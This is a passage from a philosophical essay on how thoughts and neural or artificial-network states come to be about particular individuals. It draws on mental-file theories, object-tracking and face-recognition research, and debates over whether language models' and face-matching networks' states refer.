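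Recanati gives the looser view more structure. A *mental file* is a store of information that a thinker treats as all concerning one object. The thinker opens a file on meeting something and adds whatever the contact seems to reveal. That contact determines what the file is about, even if every entry is false and another object fits the entries better. In a standard example from Donnellan, a guest at a party notices a woman drinking water from a martini glass and takes her for a man drinking a martini. The entries "man" and "drinking a martini" are both wrong, but the guest's file is about her even if there is a man with a martini in the next room. Evans could agree about this case, since the guest can see where the woman is standing. He and Recanati disagree about the steel ball, where the thinker still has the file but can no longer find its object.

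The idea of files also explains the climber's case. She has two files for one mountain, and she contradicts herself only if she puts both heights in the same file. A file needs an internal label to keep its entries together, but the label can be private and meaningless to anyone else, so the object doesn't need a public name.

### Does the object have to matter, or even exist?

Robin Jeshion accepts mental files but drops the requirement of contact with the object. One reason is that two people's mental states can work in the same way even when only one of the states has an object. A woman sees a car speeding towards her and jumps. Another woman, who merely seems to see a car, jumps for the same reason. Jeshion wants to classify thoughts by the job they do in the mind, so she holds that either both women's thoughts are singular or neither is.

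She still needs a rule for when the mind opens a file, because otherwise anyone could have a singular thought about the first person born in the twenty-second century just by making up a name. Her rule is that the mind opens a file on an individual only if that individual is significant to the thinker's plans, projects, feelings or motivations. Campers who find a bear's footprints by a stream, and fresh droppings after supper, have singular thoughts about the bear. A jogger who passes some large footprints on a beach, remarks "He must have big feet" and runs on does not have a singular thought about whoever left them. Leverrier's thoughts about the planet Vulcan, which did not exist, were singular because so much of his work depended on it.

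Sawyer (2012), in *Cognitivism*, doubts that we can draw this line by significance. Significance comes in degrees, while a file is presumably either open or not. If the threshold is low, the jogger's passing interest may be enough to open a file that the mind soon discards. She proposes separating a thought's form from its success. A thought has *singular form* if the thinker thinks it through a file, whether or not the file has an object. It is a *successful* singular thought only if there is an object and the thinker is acquainted with it. She widens acquaintance to include contact through traces, provided the thinker perceives the trace and it was left by something that exists. The campers and the jogger both meet these conditions. Leverrier's thoughts about Vulcan had singular form but were not successful.

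Sawyer's distinction is useful beyond this dispute, because evidence that a state works like a file is not evidence that it is about anything. Her account of traces needs more work, though. In one of Jeshion's examples, a passer-by sees a parking ticket on a windscreen and says "she'll be upset", meaning the car's owner. The ticket is a trace of the traffic warden at least as much as of the owner. Sawyer offers her two conditions as necessary, not sufficient, and neither explains why the thought is about the owner rather than the warden.

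### Keeping hold of an object by eye

The psychologists Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs proposed in *The reviewing of object files* (1992) that the visual system opens a short-lived record, called an *object file*, for each object in view and updates it as the object moves or changes. For example, onlookers who shout that it's a bird, then a plane, then Superman change their whole description but still take themselves to be talking about one thing.

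In one kind of experiment, a letter appeared briefly inside each of two boxes. The letters vanished, the empty boxes moved, and a letter appeared in one of them. Viewers named this letter slightly faster if it had earlier appeared in the same box than if it had appeared in the other one. Both letters had just been on the screen, so recent exposure does not explain the difference. The visual system had apparently linked each letter to its box and kept that link as the boxes moved.

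Zenon Pylyshyn asked what keeps a mental record of an object attached to that object. He proposed that early vision has a small stock of *visual indexes*, perhaps four or five, each of which can attach to one object. He compared an index to a finger resting on something. A person can keep a finger on a moving object, and use it to learn more about the object, without yet knowing what the object is. Some feature of the object, such as its sudden appearance, makes an index attach to it, but the index does not record that feature. On Pylyshyn's view, an index refers to an object without describing it, as the word "that" does when used alone.

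In *Tracking multiple independent targets* (1988), Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm tested whether people can keep track of several objects that look the same. Observers watched ten identical crosses on a screen. One to five of the crosses flashed to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved independently and unpredictably for several seconds. When something flashed at the end, observers had to say whether the flash was on a target. Since the crosses were identical, remembering a target's shape or colour could not help.

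Observers could track up to five targets. Pylyshyn and Storm tested whether they could do so by moving a single focus of attention quickly from one target to the next, storing each position and, on returning, taking whichever cross was nearest to it. They calculated that in a display whose speeds and distances made this strategy difficult, it would be at most about 40% accurate, even on generous assumptions about how fast attention can move. Human observers were 87% accurate.

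That is good evidence against scanning one target at a time, but weaker evidence for indexes that ignore all features, because the crosses always differed in position. A system could store all the target positions at once and keep updating each one to the position of the nearest cross. It would then follow each target by a description, "the cross at this position now", that it rewrites many times a second. Pylyshyn answered that the system must already be in contact with a cross to know whose new position to read. But the nearest-cross rule needs no prior contact. The rule fails when two crosses pass close together, and people tend to lose targets then too.

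Later experiments make the simple position rule less plausible. In *Tracking multiple items through occlusion* (1999), Scholl and Pylyshyn had the items pass behind barriers. Observers tracked them well if each item disappeared gradually at one edge of the barrier and reappeared gradually at the other. They did much worse if the items followed the same paths but shrank to nothing and later grew back. In *What is a visual object?* (2001), Scholl, Pylyshyn and Feldman found that people are also poor at tracking one end of a moving bar when the other end is a distractor. This bears on the problem of what a speaker names when pointing at a dog, since the speaker is also pointing at its head. The visual system seems to favour whole connected objects before the viewer applies any word or concept to them.

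The number of indexes is less certain. Alvarez and Franconeri, in *How many objects can you track?* (2007), found that people could follow up to eight items when the items moved slowly enough, but far fewer at high speed. This is what we would expect if the visual system divided a limited resource among objects, rather than having a fixed set of four or five indexes.

### Does an index refer, or does it only move attention?

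A sceptic could argue that indexes follow objects without referring to them, just as a sunflower follows the sun and nobody supposes that it refers to the sun. On this view, an object attracts some processing, the processing follows the object, and calling this reference adds nothing.

But an index seems to count as a representation even in Williams and colleagues' stricter sense, which requires a representation to have a function in guiding behaviour. An observer can use an index to decide whether a flash fell on a target, or to shift attention to one target and inspect it, whereas the sunflower does not use the sun's position in any comparable way.

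Representations can normally be wrong, and in this respect indexes look less like thoughts. Suppose a target passes close to another cross and the index jumps from one to the other. On Pylyshyn's account, an index points at whatever it is attached to, so it now points at the other cross. The observer makes an error only by treating that cross as one that flashed earlier. The index picks out the cross, but the claim that it is the *same one* has to come from somewhere else. An object file is a better candidate for a representation because it contains a record of the past, which can be wrong. For example, the file might record that this box held a T when the other box did.

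In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004), Pylyshyn gave each target its own identity at the start, such as a number. Observers could later say which items were targets much better than they could say which target was which. He suggested that they swap targets with one another more often than with non-targets, which would preserve the set of targets but mix up their identities. Alternatively, vision may mark the targets as a group without keeping a separate pointer for each. On either explanation, successful tracking alone does not show that the observer has followed each of the four targets as an individual.

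The experiments make it likely that people can keep track of several objects without words for them and without descriptions that distinguish them by appearance. This tracking provides the sort of perceptual link that Burge and Recanati appeal to. Whether the link is itself a thought about an object, or only makes one possible, depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

### The woman in the photographs

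The man is looking at prints on a table, not at the woman herself, so any visual index he forms attaches to a piece of paper. The index could help him keep track of a print as he slides it across the table, but it cannot connect two photographs taken years apart, and it is gone when he looks away. He links the twenty pictures in his pile through recognition and memory.

The prints do connect him to her, because light from her face produced them. That satisfies both of Sawyer's conditions, and on a reasonably generous reading it also gives Burge and Recanati the relation they require. They can therefore say something similar about the typical viewer, who sorts prints of two strangers into seven or eight piles. That viewer may have several files on one woman without knowing it, like the climber with her two mountains. Evans's standard is harder for the typical viewer to meet. A photograph does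 not show where its subject is now, and this viewer could not recognise her, so the viewer can think of her only as "the woman in this picture", a description linked to something the viewer can point at. The man who sorts correctly comes closer to meeting Evans's standard if he could also pick her out in person.

Suppose a month passes and his memory fades until it would match hundreds of women. For Evans, he is in the same position as the man who remembers a steel ball. For Recanati, he still has a file on her, although he can no longer do much with it. Jeshion's answer would depend on why the man cared. A witness trying to recall an attacker's face would keep a file open, but a volunteer who spent an hour sorting pictures for a psychologist might never have opened one. If all the pictures turned out to be blends of other people's faces and no such woman existed, Jeshion could still credit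 the witness with a singular thought. Sawyer would say that the thought had singular form but was about nobody.

The views also disagree about what happens if another woman looks exactly like the one in the pictures. If the lookalike lived in another galaxy, Evans could reasonably ignore her, since the man will never have to tell the two apart. If she lived in the same town, the man would accept either woman as the one in the pictures, and his ability to recognise would no longer single anyone out. Evans would have to conclude that recognition alone does not let the man think about the woman in the pictures. Recanati could say that the man is thinking about her and is mistaken when he greets the other woman. The man behaves the same way on both accounts. To know whether his greeting is a mistake, an observer would need to know which woman his memory came from, which a list of the faces he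 accepts would not show.

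## Do people identify individuals they cannot name?

Psychologists who test recognition usually know who is in each picture, and they can often check what the participant knows about that person.

Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, recall that one of them recognised a famous actor across the aisle of a plane. He could list the actor's films, including *The Godfather* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, but the name Robert Duvall came to him only a few moments later. He had identified Duvall before he could name him. But Duvall was the only actor who appeared in all the films he listed, so he also had a description that fit nobody else.

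### Words on the tip of the tongue

Brown and McNeill reported the first experiment on this kind of failure in *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon* (1966). They read 56 undergraduates the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "apse" and "sampan". Students who felt they were about to recall the word wrote down its first letter, its number of syllables and any other words that came to mind. The experimenters then read out the answer.

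The students reported 360 such states. In 233 of them, the student either accepted the answer as the missing word or recalled a different word they had been looking for. The student guessed the first letter correctly in 57% of these cases. Students looking for "sampan" came up with "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong".

This looks like partial retrieval of a word, but Brown and McNeill did not ask for guesses from students who lacked the tip-of-the-tongue feeling, so they had no baseline. Cleary and Schwartz describe experiments from 2023 in which people with the feeling offered more guesses about the word than other people did, but each guess was no more likely to be right. The feeling is more informative than these guesses. People who report it are much more likely to pick the right word from a list later, so it is fair evidence that the word is in memory.

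Cues give further evidence. Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, found that people retrieved more missing words after seeing a word that sounded similar than after seeing one with a related meaning. *Tip-of-the-Tongue States Yield Language Insights* (American Scientist, 2008) reports that cue words helped when they shared the whole first syllable with the missing word, but not when they shared only the first sound. The part of speech also mattered. "Banish" helped people find "bandanna", but "banjo" did not, perhaps because one noun competes with another. People found 37% of the missing words after a cue like "banish", compared with 25% after an unrelated word. When they had said that they did not know the answer at all, they found about 5% after either kind of cue. If the cue had simply made the answer easier to guess, it should have helped in both situations. The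 same comparison is useful when an experimenter gives a language model the start of an answer.

"Sampan" is a word for a kind of boat, but Yarmey (1973), in *I recognize your face but I can't remember your name*, studied names of individuals, using fifty famous faces. People searching for a name first worked out the person's profession, where they had most often seen the person, and how recently. Like the psychologist on the plane, they knew a lot about the person but couldn't recall the name.

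### Patients who lose names but not people

Brain damage can make it permanently hard to retrieve names. In *proper-name anomia*, a patient has great difficulty retrieving the names of people or places but can still produce ordinary nouns. In 1988 Carlo Semenza and Marina Zettin described a patient, PC, who could not name relatives or celebrities from photographs but could say correctly who they were. *Evidence From Aphasia For the Role of Proper Names* (Semenza, 1989) describes a second patient with the same difficulty, who also could not learn arbitrary pairings of words.

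Semenza took this to support a view close to Mill's, that names only refer to their bearers. But a follower of Frege could accept the same finding. A name might present its bearer in a particular way and still be hard to retrieve, because nothing about the bearer suggests how the name sounds.

Healthy people have a milder form of the same difficulty. *Modulation of proper name recall by transcranial direct current stimulation* (Fresnoza, Mayer and colleagues, 2022) describes the *Baker/baker effect*, in which people remember that a stranger is a baker much more easily than that his surname is Baker. The two words sound the same, but people associate the occupation with bread, ovens and shops, while the surname gives almost no information about the man. In an influential model from 1986, a familiar face activates a stored record of that face, then facts about the person, and finally the name.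 The model has no direct route from the face to the name, so it predicts that people will often know someone's occupation without knowing the name, but will rarely know the name without the occupation.

Patients with damage near the front of the left temporal lobe often have trouble with names, so Fresnoza and colleagues expected that one form of mild electrical stimulation there would improve recall of surnames. Instead, their 27 volunteers gave more wrong surnames with it than with sham stimulation. The opposite form, which should have impaired recall, had no significant effect. The region seems to play some part in recalling names, but the experiment provides little evidence about what it does.

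PC is good evidence that people can identify someone without producing a name, but he could still describe the people he identified.

### Recognising a face without realising it

*Acquired prosopagnosia* is the loss of the ability to recognise faces after brain injury. A patient may know a great deal about Paul McCartney and recognise his voice, but a photograph of him brings to mind neither his name nor any fact about him. In the 1980s, researchers found that some of these patients still responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar faces. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2024) reviews this *covert recognition*.

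*Skin conductance*, which rises when a person sweats slightly, differed between familiar and unfamiliar faces even when the patient reported no difference. This shows only that the face registered as familiar, because a single state meaning "seen before" could produce the same response to McCartney and to the patient's neighbour.

In a more specific test, patients learned to pair faces with names faster when the names were correct. McCartney's face, for example, must therefore have been connected more strongly with his name than with the false one. If the false name belonged to a politician, though, the face would only need to have activated the idea of a musician. Russell Bauer's 1984 experiment was more specific still. His patient looked at a familiar face while hearing five names, and the patient's skin response tended to be largest for the correct one, although he could not pick it out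 when asked.

Mazzi, Massironi and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Deficits in a Patient With Alzheimer's Disease*, studied a woman who could identify only one of the famous faces they showed her, an elderly Silvio Berlusconi. Given two pictures of one person and one of another, she could not find the odd one out. Yet an electrical brain response that normally differs between famous and unfamiliar faces still varied with the faces she saw. Like skin conductance, such a response can be evidence that a face is familiar without being evidence of whose face it is.

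The evidence is stronger if the patient later identifies the person. Researchers showed patient PV eight faces together, and she could not name any of them. When they told her that all eight people had the same profession, she said that they were politicians, named seven and gave biographical details of the eighth. These were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years. There are far too many politicians for her to have guessed. But the method failed completely with singers and television personalities, and when PV saw the faces one at a time again, she recognised none of them.

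Pitcher and colleagues tested a patient called Herschel, who had lost the ability to recognise most faces after two strokes. They showed him six photographs of each of ten famous people, first one at a time, mixed with pictures of strangers, and then all six pictures of each person together. In the first session, he could not recognise six of the celebrities from any single photograph, but he identified three of those six, King Charles, Paul McCartney and Priti Patel, from the sets. Five weeks later, he again recognised McCartney only from the set. He never mistook a stranger for someone he knew, and he could talk about all the celebrities when he read their names.

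The sets stayed on the screen until Herschel answered, whereas each single picture appeared for three seconds. He had also seen the pictures once before he saw the sets. Seeing them again probably did not matter much, because when he went through the single pictures again after the sets, in the second session, he recognised 9 of the 60, compared with 11 the first time. The longer viewing time could still explain part of the benefit.

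It is also unclear whether Herschel had identified McCartney before he saw the set. Each picture may have weakly activated what he knew about McCartney, with six together being enough to make him aware of it. In that case, he had already identified McCartney without noticing. Alternatively, a single picture may have activated nothing about McCartney in particular, and the set may have shown how his face varies in a way that one picture could not. In that case, Herschel identified him only when he said so.

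### Does reference need consciousness?

If a patient's brain connects a face with the right man but the patient has no idea who he is, John Campbell's *Reference and Consciousness* (2002) gives a reason to doubt that the patient is thinking about that man. Campbell argues that to understand a phrase such as "that woman", a person must consciously attend to the woman.

Suppose two people are looking across a crowded room, and one keeps making remarks about "that woman". The listener can see the crowd but cannot pick her out. When asked to guess what she is wearing and where she is standing, he guesses correctly, because his visual system is using information about her that he is not aware of. Campbell thinks the listener still does not know who the speaker means, and that he finds out only when the woman stands out from the crowd in his visual experience.

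Campbell explains this by saying that someone who knows what "that woman" refers to should be able to see why looking in a certain place is a good way to check claims about her. Conscious attention lets a person see this, but the guesser just finds himself with answers. A critic could reply that the guesser might learn from experience that his guesses are reliable, which would give him a reason to trust them. But he might be thinking of her only by a description, "whoever my guesses are about".

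Covert recognition is consistent with Campbell's view, because the patient sees the face perfectly well. Herschel can attend to a picture of McCartney and think "that man has dark hair", which satisfies Campbell's condition, but he does not realise that this man is McCartney. Like the climber with two files on Mont Blanc, he has one mental file on the man in the picture and an older one on McCartney. In patients with covert recognition, the two files are connected well enough to speed up learning a name, but not well enough for the patient to use what is in one file when thinking with the other.

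Blindsight is a harder case for Campbell. People with blindsight have damage to the main visual area of the brain and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can point to a light there when pressed to guess. In 1999 Robert Kentridge and colleagues found that a cue in the blind area could direct one such patient's attention even when he was not aware of the cue, so attention does not always require awareness. Campbell can accept this and still deny that the patient understands "that light", since his claim concerns conscious attention. Someone who thinks reliable pointing is enough for reference will disagree, and the experiment does not settle who is right.

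Even if Campbell is right, his argument is about what it takes for a person to know what a phrase refers to. A state in the person's visual system might be about the light without the person knowing it. Burge's view, which ties perceptual reference to a creature's relation to its surroundings, is more compatible with this possibility than Campbell's is.

### Cells that respond to one person

Recordings from single nerve cells give some idea of what a brain state about one person might look like. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers obtain them. Surgeons place electrodes in the brains of some patients with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Very fine wires at the electrode tips can record the activity of individual cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. The patients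 look at about a hundred pictures of celebrities, relatives, animals and landmarks, usually six times each.

On average, a cell in this region responds to only 1–3% of the pictures. The best-known example fired for seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people and things. Many of these *concept cells* also respond to the person's written name, or to a computer voice saying it. Researchers could often tell from the cells' activity which person the patient was looking at, but generally not which photograph.

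The cell fired for Aniston's written name, which it would not do if it encoded only the distances between her eyes, nose and mouth. Its activity seems to depend on what the patient knows about her, and not just on what she looks like.

The Aniston cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, but not for pictures of Aniston with her then-husband, Brad Pitt. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, suggest that the cell probably stood for the series. If so, it should also respond to the other members of the cast. Alternatively, seeing Kudrow may have made the patient think of Aniston. The cell could then stand for Aniston even though it fired when she was not in the picture.

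Learning can also change which pictures a cell responds to. In one experiment, researchers found a cell that responded to one picture and not to another, then repeatedly showed the patient a composite of the two, such as Aniston in front of the Eiffel Tower. After several presentations, the cell began to respond to the second picture as well. Its activity alone does not distinguish its relation to the Eiffel Tower from its relation to Aniston, though it would be odd to conclude that it had come to stand for both in the same way.

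Rey and colleagues estimate, as an upper limit, that each cell helps represent 50 to 150 different people or things, and that up to a million cells help represent a single person. A group of cells could then single out Aniston even if every cell in it also responded to somebody else. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, defends the rival idea of *grandmother cells*, each of which represents one complex concept by itself. However, Roy's evidence includes cells that respond to any animal or any house. Such cells may show that a single cell can represent a category, but they are not evidence that one can represent an individual.

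One patient had a cell that fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Bahá'í temple in India, and he turned out not to distinguish the two buildings. As with the lookalike who lives in the same town, the responses alone do not show what the cell represented. It might have stood for the Opera House and fired mistakenly for the temple, or stood for any building with that kind of roof.

The cells' activity is also related to consciousness. When patients saw pictures very briefly, the cells fired if the patient recognised the picture but not otherwise, even though the picture and its duration were the same. Kubska and Kamiński report later work that found some response without conscious perception, so the relation is probably a matter of degree.

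The patients already knew the names of most of the celebrities, so the cells' responses to them are not clear evidence of identification without a name. Some cells came to respond to the researchers, whom the patients had met only after entering hospital. A cell that responded to different pictures of a nurse whose name the patient had never heard would be more relevant evidence.

### Individuals before words

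Adults who cannot produce a particular name still have a language, which might help them identify the individual. Studies of infants can test whether people can keep track of separate objects before they have words for them.

In 1996 Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed infants a screen. A toy, such as a duck, came out from one side and went back, and then a different toy, such as a ball, came out from the other side and went back. An adult would conclude that two toys were behind the screen. The experimenters then removed the screen to reveal either both toys or only one, and measured how long the infants looked, assuming that infants look longer at what they do not expect. Twelve-month-olds looked at the single toy longer than expected, but ten-month-olds did not. However, ten-month-olds who had first seen both toys at the same time also seemed to expect two.

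Infants whose parents said they understood words for some of the toys did better, which suggests that words help. Xu tested this in 2002 with nine-month-olds, who seemed to expect two toys if they had heard "a duck" for one and "a ball" for the other, but not if they had heard "a toy" for both or a different tone for each.

Other results make it unlikely that words are necessary. In 1998, Teresa Wilcox and Renée Baillargeon used simpler displays and found that younger infants succeeded. Wilcox later found that infants of four and a half months could use differences in shape and size to tell objects apart. In 2008, Natacha Mendes and colleagues found that great apes who saw one kind of food go into a box, and then pulled out another kind, kept searching for the first. Words may still help infants with a demanding task.

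These experiments test how many objects infants expect, not whether infants can tell which object is which. An infant who expects a duck and a ball need not distinguish this duck from another one just like it. In an experiment that Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues published in 1995, infants could not rely on appearance. An object came out from behind one screen and went back, and then an identical object came out from behind a second screen, without anything having crossed the gap between them. Four-month-olds seemed to infer that there were two objects, but they may have represented them by location, as the thing behind this screen and the thing behind that one. The same difficulty arises for adults who track identical crosses.

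Infants also prefer one particular person long before they speak. Within days of birth, they look longer at their mother's face than at a stranger's. But in a 1995 study, Olivier Pascalis and colleagues had both women wear scarves over their hair, and the preference disappeared. The newborns had apparently been relying on the outline of the hair and head, so another woman with a similar outline might have attracted them just as much.

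## What makes a network's internal state about one particular thing?

An activation in an artificial network, like a newborn's preference for its mother, can depend on a feature that many women share. Suppose a face-matching network computes nearly the same activation for every photograph of a woman called Ana, and different activations for everyone else in a large collection. The activation might depend only on her hairline, which women outside the collection could share. Even if it stayed the same through haircuts, glasses and thirty years of ageing, something else would have to make it about Ana rather than anyone who looks like her.

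Philosophers usually explain a state's content by what causes the state, by what evolution or learning selected it to do, or by a match between the relations among states and the relations among things. Most theories combine at least two of these.

### What the activation indicates

A state carries information about a condition if the condition is more or less probable when the state occurs. Write r for the occurrence of the activation. It carries information about whether a photograph shows Ana if

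P(Ana | r) ≠ P(Ana)

where the left side is the probability that the photograph shows Ana, given that the activation occurs. Imagine 1,000 photographs, ten of them of Ana, and suppose the activation occurs for those ten and no others. A photograph drawn at random has a 1% chance of showing Ana. If it produces the activation, the chance is 100%.

Now suppose Ana has an identical twin, Bea. Someone adds ten photographs of Bea to the collection, and they produce the activation too. A photograph that produces it now has only a 50% chance of showing Ana, although the network hasn't changed. So what the activation indicates depends on who else might be photographed. Similarly, on Evans's view of recognition, a lookalike mattered if she lived in the same town.

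Information alone also can't explain how the network could be mistaken. If Bea's photographs produce the activation as reliably as Ana's, the activation indicates that one of the twins is in the picture, which is true every time. To say that the network has confused Bea with Ana, we need a reason to think that only Ana's photographs *should* produce the activation.

### What training selected it to do

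*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain what a state is about by its function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only pumping is their function, because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because evolution kept them for responding to edges. If one of these cells fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents. A detector can have a function even if it often makes errors. For example, an animal's predator detector may raise many false alarms, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator.

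Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this approach to language models, which are networks trained to predict text. They ask whether the lists of numbers inside such a model can be about anything in the world, or whether human readers supply all the meaning. Researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links between words and sensory images and links among words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, answers their question. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees on this point but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

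On one account, referential grounding has two conditions. The state must carry causal information about the thing, possibly through a long and indirect chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have favoured the state because it carried that information, so that carrying it became the state's function.

Language models can meet the causal condition because the text they are trained on was written by people who interact with the world. Most people can likewise talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. For the condition on history, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on *preference tuning*, a later stage of training that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Factual accuracy is one of the usual standards, and it depends on the world, so this training tends to preserve states that carry information about the world.

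They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Its activations encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When Nanda and colleagues edited an activation to represent one piece as flipped, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. This is good evidence that the activations represent a position. But the same activations would presumably occur in any game with the same sequence of moves, so the experiment does not show that they are about one particular board.

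Neither condition involves words, so both can apply to a face-matching network. A camera gives such a network a much shorter causal link to Ana than text would. The network's function depends on how engineers trained it. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a model trained on images and text, has referential grounding, because they think its training gave its states no function that concerns the world beyond the data. A network that receives pixels might represent only patterns of pixels. The case for referential grounding seems stronger for a face-matching network if its training rewarded similar activations for two photographs of the same person, because whether they show the same person depends on who stood in front of the camera.

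### Flies and small dark things

Jerry Fodor objected to teleosemantics using the example of a frog that snaps at flies. If all the small, dark, flying things around the frog are flies, its evolutionary history fits two descriptions equally well. The frog's visual state could have the function of detecting flies or of detecting small, dark, flying things. Similarly, training may have favoured the network's activation for Ana because it responded to Ana or because it responded to faces of a certain shape.

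A varied training set makes it less plausible that the network's internal state is about a type of face rather than about one person, Ana. Suppose the set includes pictures of Ana at twenty and at sixty, with and without glasses, and before and after an operation on her nose, along with pictures of several women who resemble her and have their own labels. No simple description of a face would fit all her pictures and exclude the others. A critic can still propose a complicated type, such as "anyone whose face could look like any of these". That type explains less naturally why the training worked, but the training record does not rule it out.

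Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries of this kind misguided, because they treat theories of content as scientific theories meant to explain how systems work. That attitude is reasonable for edge detectors, since little in neuroscience depends on whether we say they represent edges or sharp changes in brightness. It is less satisfying here, because the question is whether a state is about a woman or a type of face. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, in a post on the Brains Blog, that networks may divide up the world in ways that do not match human concepts. If so, a state might be about something like Ana in indoor light, rather than Ana herself or a type of face.

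Engineers usually train a face-matching network on many people and then use it on others. This raises a further difficulty, because if Ana was not in the training set, training cannot have selected any state for responding to her. A teleosemanticist could say that training gave the network the general function of producing matching activations for whoever is in the pictures, so when Ana is in the picture, the activation is about her. This seems plausible, but on this version the function does not single Ana out, and she is the referent because she caused this photograph.

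### A map fits more than one city

A street map of Paris is useful because distances on the paper correspond to distances between streets. On structural theories of content, a set of states can represent a set of things in a similar way. Let f pair each activation with a thing, and let d be the distance between two activations. The structures match, at least roughly, if

d(a, b) < d(a, c) whenever f(a) is more similar to f(b) than to f(c)

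For example, the activation for "red" should be closer to the one for "orange" than to the one for "green".

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several experiments that found such matches in models trained on text. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 some colour words with the numerical codes that computers use to display those colours, and the model produced good codes for other colour words. In 2021 Liétard and colleagues estimated the geographical coordinates of cities and countries from the internal representations of several language models. Their estimates were better than chance for every model, and more accurate for the larger ones.

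These results show that a network can learn a good deal of structure from text alone. But matching structure can't single out one object when another matches equally well, as an exact replica of Paris would match a street map of the city. The same problem can arise within a single network. Suppose activation a is paired with Ana and activation b with her twin, Bea, and that Ana resembles each other person exactly as much as Bea does. Pairing a with Bea and b with Ana would preserve every similarity relation, so the structure doesn't determine which pairing is correct.

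If the twins differed slightly, a detailed enough structure might fit only one pairing. The activation would then pick out Ana as whoever has a certain place in the pattern of resemblances. That is a description in numbers, and it would also fit an exact copy of Ana in identical surroundings elsewhere in the universe.

### Borrowing a name from the training text

Language models may also be connected to individuals through the names they produce, because people already use those names. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask us to imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A text message with the same sentence arrives from Luke, a student whose only information about Peano is this false claim, which he has just read. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about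 Peano, because his use of the name is part of a practice that goes back to Peano himself.

Suppose a language model trained on the sentence that Luke read produces the same words. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the strings in its training data have histories of use, which can settle what they refer to whether or not the model has any access to those histories. This is their answer to the sceptic who says that the model receives only strings of symbols, and that no arrangement of symbols can determine what they stand for. They think that whether the model's words refer depends mainly on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers who use the name for Peano, and they don't claim to have proved that the words do refer.

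One argument that language models can refer to things uses the story of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber where a text screen is his only contact with the outside world. If he learned to use the screen fluently, most people would probably accept that he could refer to Peano. But Izzy has a mind and could intend to use the name "Peano" as other people do. Kripke's account requires this intention of anyone who borrows a name, and a language model may not have it.

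Mandelkern and Linzen reply that, since small children can use names, the required intention must be at most implicit. They leave open whether a model could have it, and name the philosopher Gary Ostertag as someone who develops the case against. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that no special intention is necessary. He says that even if language models have no mental states like ours, names in their output can inherit reference from the training data, because training preserves the connection. Jessica Pepp has also defended reference without intentions. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy, replying to Mandelkern and Linzen, accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions such as proper names, but object to generalizing from it about reference in language models.

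Koch's case for names is fairly strong, but it is about the words a model produces, not what the model itself refers to. The word "Peano" in a model's output could refer to Peano even if no activation inside the model is about him, just as someone can repeat a foreign sentence containing his name without thinking about him.

Arguments that a network can refer to someone by inheriting a name do not support the claim that a face-matching network's activation refers to Ana if the network has never received a name for her. The objection that networks lack the necessary intentions does not count against the claim either, because it concerns what a speaker must do to borrow a word, and this network has not borrowed one. The same is true of some states in a language model. Suppose a model's training text contains two thousand unsigned letters by one person, whom nobody names anywhere, and the model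 develops an activation that occurs only for her letters. The text connects the activation to her, but not through a name. If the activation is about her, Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions, or something like them, must explain why.

### Lucie's loan application

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which scores people who apply for loans. When Lucie applies, it receives about 100,000 numbers that encode such things as her finances and her activity on social media, and it gives her a low score. Her bank reports that Lucie is a high risk. But the name "Lucie" may play no significant part in the calculation. If C stands for everything the program has received about her, its output could just mean:

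Something satisfying C is high risk.

That would be a descriptive thought, if a program can have thoughts. It would also be fragile, because with so many entries, some are bound to be false of Lucie, and then she would not satisfy C.

Cappelen and Dever therefore treat C as a mental file. Following Evans's work on names, they hold that a body of information is about its *dominant source*, the object that most of the important information came from. If most of what matters in C came from Lucie, the output is about her, even if the system has no name for her and some entries came from a stranger's bank account. Similarly, if three mislabelled pictures of Bea end up among two hundred of her sister Ana, the network has some misinformation about Ana, but its state does not become about both sisters.

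The proposal has two gaps. First, Cappelen and Dever state their principle for information supplied during training, but Lucie's details reach SmartCredit when she applies, after training has ended. The principle would have to cover later input as well. Second, a thinker must *treat* the entries in a mental file as concerning one object. The bank sent Lucie's details together, but this does not show that SmartCredit treats them as details of one person, since it might simply add up 100,000 risk factors.

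Evans denied that counting entries settles which source is dominant, and Cappelen and Dever think the answer depends partly on the interests of the people who use the system. In one of their examples, a program that assesses the economy from data about the whole United States gradually comes to rely on the data from California. Whether its output is about the country or California may depend on which reading gives users more knowledge, and on what they want the knowledge for. This view conflicts with Coelho Mollo and Millière's aim of finding content that does not depend on human interpretation. If the bank's interests help to determine that SmartCredit's state is about Lucie, the state does not have that content independently of the bank.

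### A profile instead of a link

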